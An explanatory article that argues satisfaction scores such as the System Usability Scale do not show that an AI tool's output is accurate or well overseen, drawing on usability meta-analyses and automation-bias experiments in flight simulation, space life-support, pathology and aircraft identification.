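# Do high usability ratings show that an AI tool's output is good? Satisfaction scores, automation bias and human oversight

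## What usability ratings measure, and what they are used to show

A usability rating is a user's own judgement of how easy and pleasant a tool is to use. Organisations usually collect it by questionnaire. The most widely used questionnaire, the System Usability Scale (SUS), converts ten answers into a score from 0 to 100. Usability ratings, like star ratings and thumbs-up clicks, are satisfaction measures, which record how well users like a tool. For most of the scale's history, the tools were office programs, websites and phones. Many are now artificial intelligence (AI) tools that write, summarise or recommend, and people can easily mistake a high score for evidence that such a tool's work is sound or that it is carefully supervised.

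Suppose a company's legal department tries an AI tool that summarises long contracts. After a month the staff fill in the SUS, and their scores average 85. Their manager reports that the tool produces accurate summaries and that staff check them well. That report rests on three separate claims: the tool is pleasant to use, its summaries are correct, and its users catch the summaries that are wrong. The staff answered questions only about the first. To test the other two, someone would have to compare the summaries with the contracts to find the errors, then count how many of those errors the staff had caught.

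The department is invented, but people do use SUS scores to make practical decisions. Bentley University's *What every client should know about SUS scores* advises clients that a high score can support the case against a major update. That advice is reasonable if the worry is a confusing menu, but the score may have no bearing on whether one summary in twenty misstates a contract.

### The System Usability Scale

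John Brooke devised the System Usability Scale (SUS) in the mid-1980s while running a programme to improve office software at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer. Customers came to a laboratory and worked through exercises, often with some frustration, so he needed a questionnaire short enough that they would finish it. *SUS: A quick and dirty usability scale* (Brooke, 1995) describes how he began with 50 candidate statements and two programs, one that people agreed was very easy to use and one that was almost impossible even for experts. Twenty colleagues rated both programs on every statement, and Brooke kept ten of the statements that drew the most extreme answers. This procedure selected statements that separate easy programs from hard ones, but it did not test whether they could separate a program that gives right answers from one that gives wrong answers.

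Respondents mark each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable to the tool and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, so the scoring reverses the even ones. The score for an odd item is the answer minus 1, and the score for an even item is 5 minus the answer. Each item therefore scores between 0 and 4 points, and multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a total between 0 and 100. Brooke's worked example follows, with the statements shortened.

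| Item | Statement | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would like to use it often | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 2 | Needlessly complex | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 3 | Easy to use | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 4 | Would need technical help | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 5 | Functions fit together well | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 6 | Too inconsistent | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 7 | Most people would learn it fast | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 8 | Cumbersome | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
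| 9 | Felt very confident using it | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 10 | Had a lot to learn before starting | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| | **Sum** | | **22** |
| | **SUS score** | | **22 × 2.5 = 55** |

Sauro (2011), in *SUStisfied?*, pooled almost 500 studies with more than 5,000 users and found an average score of 68, which has become the usual benchmark, so a score of 55 is poor. A score of 70 is higher than those of about 56 percent of the products in that collection, and anything above 79 is in the top 15 percent. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. Brooke, in *SUS: A Retrospective* (2013), says he chose that range as internal marketing, because managers understood it faster than a range of 10 to 50. The legal department's 85 means that staff rated the tool higher than most products are rated, not that 85 percent of the summaries were right.

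No item in the table concerns the correctness of the output. Item 9 comes closest, but a person can feel very confident using a system, in the sense of knowing what to click, without having any view on whether its answers are true. Bad output could lower the score through item 6, on inconsistency, if the tool contradicts itself, or through item 1, if users have caught the tool in mistakes and no longer want to use it. Both effects depend on the user noticing that the output is bad. The manager also cannot read item 9 alone as a measure of justified confidence, since Brooke warns that the scores of single items are not meaningful on their own.

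Some of Sauro's other findings suggest that a rating may depend little on how well people know what a tool produces. He found no statistically significant difference between the SUS scores of people who had looked at a website for five seconds and those of people who had spent ten minutes on two tasks. Five seconds is enough time to take in a layout, but not to check a contract summary. Brooke's summary of this research, however, says that scores given after about ten minutes did differ, for reasons nobody has explained. Repeat visitors to a website rated it 11 percent higher than newcomers did.

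### Where accuracy sits in the definition of usability

Part of the confusion comes from the word "usability". ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international standard, defines it as the extent to which particular users in a particular setting can reach their goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the time, effort and money they spend relative to the results. Satisfaction is how well their physical, mental and emotional responses to using the tool meet their needs and expectations. ISO reviewed the standard in 2023 and kept it in force.

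On this definition, accuracy is part of usability, and a tool that gives lawyers a false picture of their contracts is to that extent unusable, however much they enjoy it. But the SUS covers only the third component, satisfaction. Brooke, who chaired the group that drafted the standard's first edition, designed the scale as a quick measure of satisfaction, and his 1995 chapter put the quality of the output under effectiveness. A manager who knows the standard could reasonably assume from the label "usability score" that someone has already checked the accuracy.

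Even before generative AI, researchers sometimes evaluated tools without assessing what people produced with them. Hornbæk (2006), in *Current practice in measuring usability*, reviewed 180 studies published between 1999 and 2002 in leading journals and conferences on human-computer interaction. In 22 percent, the researchers neither measured effectiveness nor controlled for it, for instance by counting only correctly completed tasks. In 4 percent, they had experts assess the outcome of the work. Practice may have improved since.

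The omission may matter less when users can tell whether they have succeeded. In *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability an Exaggeration?*, Lewis defends the idea that the three components of usability are related. He reasons that users of a properly built system will complete their tasks quickly and successfully, and will be "sufficiently aware of this" to feel satisfied. Satisfaction would then be a fair, if noisy, sign of success. Someone who tries to book a flight generally knows if they end up without a ticket, but someone who reads a fluent summary with a wrong termination date may not discover the error for months.

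Before Brooke worked on office software, he studied displays and decision aids for doctors and operators of industrial plants. He recalls that users' opinions were not a major factor in that work. It mattered more that people reached the right conclusion with little effort and few mistakes, because the consequences could be serious. Opinions mattered for office systems because a program with a bad reputation cost more to support and was harder to sell. An AI summariser in the legal department looks like office software, but the staff use it as a decision aid.

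### Output quality, trust and reliance

From here on, output quality means how correct and complete a tool's output is when judged against a known answer or by independent experts. If two outside lawyers compare 200 summaries with the contracts and find material errors in 14, their count measures output quality, whereas the staff's impression that the summaries are good is a measure of satisfaction, even if it is right.

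Human oversight means that a person checks an AI's work and has the ability and authority to correct or stop it. The best-known threat to oversight is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, which lets the aid's errors through. An employee with automation bias reads the summary and approves the contract without opening it. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), conclude from a review of experiments that the bias produces two kinds of error when aids are imperfect. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. For example, the summary gives the notice period as 90 days when it is 30, and the employee puts 90 in the calendar. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, the summary leaves out a penalty clause, and nobody in the department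 learns of it.

Asking people how far they trust a tool gives incomplete evidence of automation bias, because trust is different from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting, changing or rejecting the output. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A paralegal who says in a survey that a summariser is unreliable, but approves forty of its summaries unread, has low trust and high reliance.

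Whether high or low trust is good depends on what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities, overtrust when it exceeds them, and distrust when it falls short of them. In their example of overtrust, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can also do harm, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) similarly define trust as calibrated when the trustworthiness a user perceives matches the system's actual trustworthiness.

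Lee and See also note that trust can be more or less specific. If the summariser handles short supply agreements well and leases badly, a well-calibrated lawyer trusts it on the supply agreements and reads every lease. A single overall score cannot record that difference. Nor can a questionnaire alone establish calibration, which depends on how well the tool performs as well as how much the user trusts it. A trust rating of 6 out of 7 might be too high for one summariser and too low for another, and only measuring output quality would show which.

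### Correlation and criterion validity

A measure that does not directly record an outcome can still be useful if it predicts that outcome. Researchers call the degree to which it does so criterion validity. A driving theory test has criterion validity for safe driving if people with higher marks go on to have fewer accidents. The SUS would have criterion validity for output quality if independent experts found fewer errors in summaries from tools with higher scores.

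The usual yardstick is the correlation coefficient, written *r*. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the points on a graph of one measure against the other lie exactly on a rising straight line; at −1 they lie on a falling one; at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Take four imaginary summarising tools with SUS scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, whose summaries are correct in 82, 88, 76 and 94 percent of cases. To get *r*, write down how far each value lies from its own average (−15, −5, 5 and 15 for the ratings; −3, 3, −9 and 9 for accuracy), multiply the pairs and add them up, which gives 120. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

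*r* = 120 / √(500 × 180) = 120 / 300 = 0.4

The tool with the highest rating is also the most accurate, yet the tool rated 80 is the worst of the four.

Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line prediction from the ratings accounts for. Here *r* is 0.4, so that share is 16 percent. The ratings are a weak guide in practice, because using them to predict a tool's accuracy reduces the typical error by only about 8 percent compared with guessing the average.

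A correlation also can't show the manager whether any of the tools is accurate enough. If all four became 30 points less accurate, *r* would still be 0.4, because it depends on the differences between the tools and not on their overall level of accuracy. And a correlation among the users of one tool, where happier people finish more tasks, does not establish that the better-liked of two tools is more accurate.

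How valid the SUS is depends heavily on what it is compared with. The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), an expert review in a catalogue of research questionnaires at George Mason University, notes that the original publication reported no test of reliability or validity. Later work supplied much of this evidence, mostly by comparing the scale with other measures of opinion. Brooke cites correlations of 0.79 and 0.948 with two longer usability questionnaires. Sauro finds that SUS scores account for 30 to 50 percent of the variation in people's willingness to recommend a product, but only around 10 percent of the variation in task performance (*r* of about 0.32). The scale is therefore a good measure of what people think of a tool. The 10 percent figure comes from conventional software, where users can often tell whether they have succeeded, and may not apply to AI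 tools.

The remaining questions are whether usability ratings predict output quality and whether they show how well people oversee the output. The answers could differ, because quality and oversight vary independently. For example, one office's summariser might get 20 summaries in 1,000 wrong, with staff catching 2 of them, while another office's gets 100 in 1,000 wrong, with staff catching 82. In both offices, 18 wrong summaries go through. The error-catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers identify as wrong, is 10 percent in the first office and 82 percent in the second, and staff in either might give their tool a usability rating of 85.

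## Satisfaction and performance in tests of conventional software

In a usability test, volunteers carry out set tasks with a program while researchers record how long they take, how many errors they make and whether they finish. The volunteers usually rate the program too. Researchers have argued since the early 1990s about how closely these ratings match performance.

### Do people prefer the program they work best with?

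In 1994, Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy examined 113 comparisons between systems, drawn from 57 published studies. In about three quarters of them, users preferred the system with which they had performed better. Random choice would pick the better of two systems half the time, so users' opinions were about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Nielsen and Levy concluded that choosing by opinion alone offers "a reasonably large chance of success", but that in many cases users prefer systems that are "measurably worse for them" (quoted in Pittas, 2002, *"Usability Must Die"?*, a post to a mailing list for information architects).

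Hornbæk's *Usability of Information Visualization* (2001) reprints a reply that he, Erik Frøkjær and Morten Hertzum published in 2000. They read performance in the 113 comparisons as efficiency, such as how fast people worked. They add that Nielsen and Levy had not come across any study that compared satisfaction with effectiveness. If they are right, the three-quarters figure shows that people tend to like the faster system, but not whether they like the one that leads them to correct answers.

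Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk based their reply on an experiment with 87 computer science students. Each student had 20 questions to answer about programming graphical interfaces, such as which component to use when someone must choose exactly one option from a group. They looked up the answers in a set of manuals using five methods: browsing a table of contents, typing logical queries, building queries in a Venn diagram, using a version that offered all three, and leafing through paper copies. One of the researchers graded the answers from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (brilliant). After exclusions, 1,555 answers from 83 students remained, representing 648 hours of work.

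The reported correlation of −0.156 is between time and grade, and does not involve satisfaction. Students who took longer got slightly lower grades, with time accounting for about 2 percent of the variation. The evidence on satisfaction is thinner. During three programming tasks that followed the 20 questions, students said which search method they preferred. They overwhelmingly chose the version with all three facilities, although they did not perform best with it. On the 20 questions, that version had been the slowest, at about 31 minutes a question, with a median grade of 3. With paper manuals, students took about 16 minutes a question and earned a median grade of 4. This single experiment, with one clear favourite, is a good counterexample to the idea that preference can stand in for performance, but it can't show that the two are unrelated in general.

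Other experiments in Hornbæk's thesis tested displays that give an overview of a map, a document or a collection of documents. Between 60 and 95 percent of participants preferred the overview, but its benefits varied widely. When 20 people wrote essays about scientific papers, those using an overview got higher grades. When 32 people searched maps, the overview made no difference to how many tasks they solved correctly, and on one type of map it slowed them down. When six people searched a document collection, a graphical map of its themes slowed the search and did not improve the quality of what they found. Most of the six still thought the map was pleasant and believed they had found useful information on it.

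Frøkjær and his co-authors concluded that researchers should measure effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately unless studies in the same field show that one predicts another. They found that 11 of 19 recent studies of complex tasks had measured only one or two of the three. Only one of the 19 had analysed the correlations between the three measures. In that study, people read their email through two spoken interfaces and preferred the slower one. Their satisfaction depended most on how often the software failed to recognise their speech, a fault that is obvious to users.

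### The raw data of 73 studies

Nielsen and Levy had counted agreements because the papers they collected rarely reported enough statistics to do more. For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007), Hornbæk and Law instead requested the original data behind 386 papers published between 2003 and 2005. They obtained 73 usable datasets, 19 percent of those requested. The tasks ranged from clicking on targets to planning routes and drafting privacy rules, and the average study had 32 participants.

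In the 39 studies that measured both, effectiveness and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.164, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.102 to 0.226. This was weaker than the correlations between effectiveness and efficiency (0.247) and between efficiency and satisfaction (0.196). A correlation of 0.164 means that the two measures share 2.7 percent of their variation. If both followed a bell curve, a user from the more satisfied half would have about a 55 percent chance of being in the more successful half, compared with 50 percent by chance. Although the link was weak, 86 percent of the studies found a positive correlation.

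In studies that recorded both errors and preferences, people made errors at a rate of about 13 percent with the interface they preferred and about 18 percent with the one they did not. Someone who knew only which interface users preferred would, on average, choose better than at random, but would not know how many errors to expect.

Hornbæk and Law also found six studies in which participants judged their own success, for instance by rating their answers from very good to very poor. Managers rely on similar judgements when staff report that an AI tool's summaries are accurate. The correlation between people's assessments and their actual success averaged 0.22, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The six correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, so some groups judged themselves well, while in others the people who rated themselves higher tended to do worse. Hornbæk and Law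 suggest that earlier experience or a wish to give acceptable answers might distort such judgements, but they do not settle on a cause. People were not clearly better at judging their speed, since in five studies their impressions of how quickly they had worked correlated with measured time at 0.30, again not distinguishable from zero.

Noise in researchers' home-made questionnaires would explain little of why satisfaction and effectiveness were so weakly correlated. Only 12 of the 106 satisfaction measures were standard questionnaires, and researchers had made up most of the rest themselves. A questionnaire whose items give inconsistent results adds noise, which pulls correlations towards zero. The home-made questionnaires had an average reliability of 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures this consistency. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of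 the reliability, which raises it only from 0.164 to about 0.19 (0.164 / √0.74). However, single questions may be noisier, and the correction ignores any noise in the performance measures.

The type of error matters more. Hornbæk and Law separate mistakes made while completing a task, such as a missed click, from errors in the finished result, such as a new bug in edited code. Mistakes made along the way were fairly closely correlated with efficiency (0.441), partly because a missed click slows the user down. Errors in the result had a much weaker correlation with efficiency (0.155). A wrong termination date in a contract summary is an error in the result, and it doesn't slow the reader down at the time.

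Only six of the studies judged the quality of finished work. Five graded the outcome in some way, and one used an expert's assessment. None of the six found a significant correlation between effectiveness and efficiency, so people who worked faster did not reliably produce better or worse work. Hornbæk and Law give no corresponding figure for satisfaction, so their data do not settle whether people are happier with work that experts rate highly.

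### Ratings after each task and at the end of the test

In 2009, Sauro and Lewis replied in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* with data from 90 tests of the kind that companies run on their own products. The tests included 2,286 users and 1,034 tasks. Typical tasks were filing an expense report or loading paper into a printer. The median test had only 10 users, but nearly all the tests recorded whether people completed their tasks, which most of Hornbæk and Law's studies had not done.

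Users' ratings correlated with task completion at 0.51 when they rated each task immediately after attempting it, and at 0.24 when they rated the product once, at the end of the test. The table lists these figures alongside Hornbæk and Law's. Every correlation in it is positive when performance is scored so that higher values are better.

| Source | What it compares | *r* | *r*² |
|---|---|---|---|
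| Hornbæk and Law | Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.164 | 2.7% |
| Hornbæk and Law | Actual success and users' own assessment of it | 0.22 | 4.8% |
| Sauro and Lewis | Task completion and rating after each task | 0.51 | 26% |
| Sauro and Lewis | Few errors and rating after each task | 0.44 | 19% |
| Sauro and Lewis | Task completion and rating at the end | 0.24 | 5.8% |
| Sauro and Lewis | Few errors and rating at the end | 0.16 | 2.6% |

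Much of the disagreement disappears when similar measures are compared. Sauro and Lewis believe that many of the satisfaction ratings in Hornbæk and Law's earlier collection were given at the end of a session. Sauro and Lewis's own end-of-test ratings are about as weakly related to errors as Hornbæk and Law's satisfaction measures are to effectiveness. The stronger relationships come from tests in which users rated a single task immediately after doing it, and the task had a definite end.

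The difference between the correlations of 0.51 and 0.24 somewhat overstates the effect of timing, however. The 0.51 is an average over seven ways of grouping the data, which gave results from 0.41 to 0.68. An end-of-test rating allows only one grouping, which compares each user's average performance with that user's single rating. With that grouping, ratings after each task correlated with completion at 0.42, which reduces the gap from 0.27 to 0.18. Among the 325 users for whom Sauro and Lewis had every measure, the correlations were 0.43 for ratings after each task and 0.35 for end-of-test ratings, a gap of 0.08.

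Sauro and Lewis suggest why later ratings follow performance less closely. A question asked straight after a task is about that task. When people answer a questionnaire at the end, they may also draw on past use, the brand or their dealings with customer support, and an unusually good or bad first or last task may affect their overall rating. The SUS is a questionnaire of this kind, and its first item is about future use. When staff fill it in after a month with an AI tool, their ratings are even further removed from any particular answer the tool gave them.

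In the same paper, Sauro and Lewis defend combining ratings and performance into one usability score, because all the measures correlate with one another. But they also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for a set of correlations, and found two. Task completion, time and errors were associated with one, and both kinds of rating with the other. So even in data that favour ratings, users' opinions and their performance are related but separate.

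Sauro later enlarged the collection and asked how often people fail a task and still rate it as easy. Of 19,576 attempts, 5,594 failed. Users gave the highest possible rating in 14 percent of those failures, and the equivalent of 4 out of 5 or better in about a third. Very low ratings were more informative than very high ones. About 71 percent of all attempts succeeded, compared with 83 percent of those with the top rating and only 22 percent of those with the lowest.

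Sauro thinks one major reason users can fail a task and still be satisfied is that they do not always realize they failed. Those who do realize it mostly give low ratings. He does not report how many of the satisfied users who failed were unaware of it, so this explanation is plausible but unmeasured.

*Predicting Post-Task User Satisfaction With Weibull Analysis of Task Completion Times* compares how well completion rates and time measures predict satisfaction with business software. It covers 68 tasks, each attempted by 14 to 18 people who rated their satisfaction immediately afterwards. Completion rate alone accounted for 35 percent of the differences in average satisfaction between tasks (a correlation of about 0.59). "Think time", a measure of how long people needed to work out what to do, excluding the minimum time for clicking and waiting, alone accounted for 66 percent. Once the statistical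 model included the time measures, completion rate added nothing to the prediction.

The study left out tasks that half or more of the participants had failed, which may make completion look less important than it is, and think time and completion were closely related. Still, the result suggests that people were rating how hard the task was at least as much as the outcome. This makes it risky to apply these correlations to AI tools, because a tool that writes the summary itself removes most of the difficulty whether the summary is right or wrong.

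### How averaging strengthens a correlation

Companies often have questionnaire scores but no performance data, because surveys are cheaper than tests. Sauro's *Predicting Task Completion with the System Usability Scale* examines whether they can infer performance from the scores. Within a single test, he reports, the correlation between post-test questionnaires (80 percent of them the SUS) and task performance was usually between 0.2 and 0.3. He says this explains 10 to 15 percent of success and failure, but squaring those correlations gives 4 to 9 percent.

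He then pooled 833 users from many tests and sorted them into eleven groups by the share of their tasks they had completed, rounded to the nearest ten percentage points. The correlation between the groups' completion rates and their average SUS scores was 0.9, so completion rate accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in those averages.

Most of that jump can come from the averaging itself. Two people who each complete 80 percent of their tasks may score the same program at 50 and 90, because one of them dislikes the colours or has had a bad morning. An average over dozens of people cancels most of these personal differences. To see how much this matters, suppose the correlation for individuals is 0.25. Completion then accounts for 0.0625 of the variation in scores and everything else accounts for 0.9375, which is 15 times as much. Eleven equal groups would hold about 76 people each.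 Averaging 76 people divides the variation from everything else by 76 and leaves the variation from completion as it was:

- Individuals: *r*² = 1 / (1 + 15) = 0.0625, so *r* = 0.25
- Group averages: *r*² = 1 / (1 + 15/76) ≈ 0.84, so *r* ≈ 0.91

Sauro's groups were not equal in size, and the calculation assumes that scores rise linearly with completion. It still gives roughly his figure, using a link between opinion and performance no stronger than the one he found within single tests.

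The 0.9 is therefore of little help in judging one user. It describes the average scores of people whom Sauro had already sorted by performance, and someone with only a questionnaire cannot do that sorting. It doesn't describe a single tool either. Averaging a tool's scores cancels out its users' personal differences, but not the effects of what they have in common, such as an attractive design or a slow server. In one of Sauro's examples, 26 people carried out the same tasks on two expense-reporting programs. They found one program much more unpleasant to use, with average SUS scores of 53 and 82, but the completion rates were 89 and 97 percent.

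Sauro also estimates completion rates from SUS scores by multiplying the score by 2.82 and subtracting 125. An average score of 68 gives a plausible 67 percent. But a score of 85, like that of the legal department with the contract summariser, gives 115 percent, and any score above about 80 gives an impossible rate of more than 100 percent. The group averages don't all fit the line either, since users who completed 60 percent of their tasks and those who completed all of them both gave average scores of about 70. Sauro concludes that surveys probably give a reasonable measure of task effectiveness "at a high level" and track major differences. A firm with many products might use them to decide which one to test first.

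Researchers have to average by system to find out whether people succeed more with better-rated systems. In 2014 Kortum and Peres compared SUS scores with success rates for a variety of products in a field study and a laboratory study. Both studies found "reliable and reasonably strong" positive correlations, for individual users and for system averages, though Kortum and Peres call them far from perfect. In the laboratory study they controlled how much success users could achieve, which makes it more likely that success influenced the ratings rather than the reverse.

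A year earlier, Peres, Pham and Phillips compared SUS scores with the results of eight usability studies and found a small but statistically significant relation. They suggest that the scale may be valid for ranking two or more systems. Eight studies are limited evidence even for that cautious use. Together with the larger collections, though, their result makes it hard to argue that SUS scores are unrelated to success in conventional software.

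### Tasks with a visible outcome

In most of these tests, users could see whether they had finished the task, as they can when booking a flight. In some of the pointing experiments in Hornbæk and Law's collection, a task could not end until the participant hit the target. Sauro and Lewis note that in standard usability tests, errors in the final result are much rarer than slips along the way and may go unnoticed by participants, which would weaken any correlation with satisfaction.

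Users have much less evidence of how well they have done when the task is to understand something. In *performance vs preference*, the consultancy Research Collective describes a test of two score reports that presented data in figures. Every user preferred the second report for its looks and type of figure, but none could correctly explain what it represented. The account omits the number of users and how well they understood the first report, so it is only an anecdote. But it shows that users can all like a document they have misread.

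An AI summary of a contract is more like the score report than the flight booking. The correlation of 0.51 comes from ratings of single tasks, and users could check the outcome of most of those tasks at a glance. Staff who score a summariser at the end of the month are rating many summaries at once, and they cannot check at a glance whether each one was accurate.

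## Experiments on whether people catch an automated aid's errors

Researchers can only count how many of an aid's errors people catch if they know where the errors are, so in most experiments they plant errors or use tasks with known answers. The better experiments also have a group that works without the aid, since people who go wrong with it might have made the same mistake alone.

### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

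Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment of this kind in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The students with the aid knew it could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

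The flights contained 100 events that called for a response. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no alert for six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. When it gave no alert, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41 percent), and students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). These misses were omission errors. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65 percent), although the gauges or the map contradicted it. Nearly a quarter of them made this commission error all six times, and only one student never made it.

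| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the difference between the other two. Students with the aid did better overall because they gained 11 correct responses on the events it handled well and lost only six on the others. The totals correctly show that the aid helped, but not that its users dealt correctly with fewer than half of the events on which it failed. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how serious a missed event is, and the total counts every event equally.

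On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, and they also underestimated how often it alerted them. In Lee and See's terms, they distrusted the aid slightly, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. A manager who surveyed them about trust would have worried about distrust rather than overreliance. The two groups did not differ in how difficult they found the tasks or how much effort they thought they had made.

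### How errors get past people who check

The simplest explanation for such errors is that people stop checking. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains them mainly in terms of attention. People with several tasks tend to shift their attention away from whatever the automation appears to be handling. However, some people do check and still miss the error.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at before they accepted a wrong diagnosis. They had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The students spent a day learning to diagnose and repair its faults, and all passed a test. On the second day, 14 worked alone and 42 had one of three aids. The simplest aid diagnosed each fault, the next also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out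 those actions once the student approved. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and instructed them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Students had to click on a reading to see it, so their clicks showed what they had checked.

After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it. Of the 14 students who worked without one, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis ranged from 36 to 50 percent across the three aids, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

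Seven of the 18 students had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had, so they had the evidence that the diagnosis was wrong on their screens. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

From this and a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an aid's errors get through:

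- People check only part of the available information.
- They see evidence against the aid and discount it.
- They look at the evidence without taking it in.

In the legal department with the contract summariser, an employee might approve a summary without opening the contract. A colleague might notice that the contract gives a notice period of 30 days, not the 90 in the summary, and assume that a later amendment explains the difference. A third might open the right page but misread 30 as 90 because they expect 90. The clicks in the first experiment can distinguish the first case from the other two. They can't show whether the 11 students discounted the evidence or failed to take it in, although their short viewing times suggest the latter. For the same reason, a log showing that reviewers opened the source document is weak evidence that they checked it.

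Students also checked less when checking took more work. They opened 98 percent of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and completed 91 percent of the steps for the most complex ones. The drop was small, but each step took only a few clicks, and comparing a summary with a 60-page contract takes much longer.

When the aids' diagnoses were correct, students using any of the three diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91 percent for those working alone, and reported less workload. They had good reason to like the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis, which misled nearly half of them.

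The proportion of people misled varies widely between experiments. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments with a similar task, in which 21 percent and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not fully checked it.

### What training and accountability change

Telling people that an aid can fail is not enough to make them catch its errors, since both Skitka's students and Manzey's had been told. Seeing it fail works better. In the earlier experiments, participants who had encountered a failure during training checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly. In their second 2012 experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures had a stronger effect than a run of reliable performance.

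Skitka's group tested other remedies in experiments published in 2000. Training that explained automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and adding a second crew member reduced neither. Participants made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The two findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it. Omission errors are harder to train away, perhaps because a missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check.

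A more accurate aid can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed significantly more of an aid's errors when its accuracy was always high than when it varied. The total number of errors that get through may still fall as an aid improves, because there are fewer to catch.

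### Experts and cadets

The students in these experiments had only just learned the tasks. Experts have more knowledge to check an aid's advice against, and there is some evidence that this protects them.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can give a false negative when a sample contains too few tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

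With the AI's help, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the AI was less helpful at the threshold of 25 percent tumour cells, which one common method of DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, experts moved their estimate across it to agree with the AI. They corrected an earlier mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38.

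Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 assisted judgements and report an automation bias rate of 7 percent, close to the 6 to 11 percent that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. The 560 judgements include many for which the AI was right, so 7 percent is not the share of its errors that experts accepted. It is therefore not comparable with the 65 percent in the flight simulator and does not show that experts are nearly immune. Estimates also vary widely in this task, and the experts never judged the images twice without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

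The differences within the group are better evidence that expertise helps. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. An earlier study they cite also found that less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed. Still, the pathology experts gave the AI almost as much weight as their own earlier estimates (0.44 against 0.55), and the two weights were nearly equal under the countdown. There were 19 harmful changes both with and without the countdown, but time pressure seemed to make them worse. Those judgements were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it.

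Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where all the features they needed were at least partly visible, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and experience of AI.

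The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable their adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they read that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. The public changed theirs about equally often in both conditions (11.7 and 11.4 percent).

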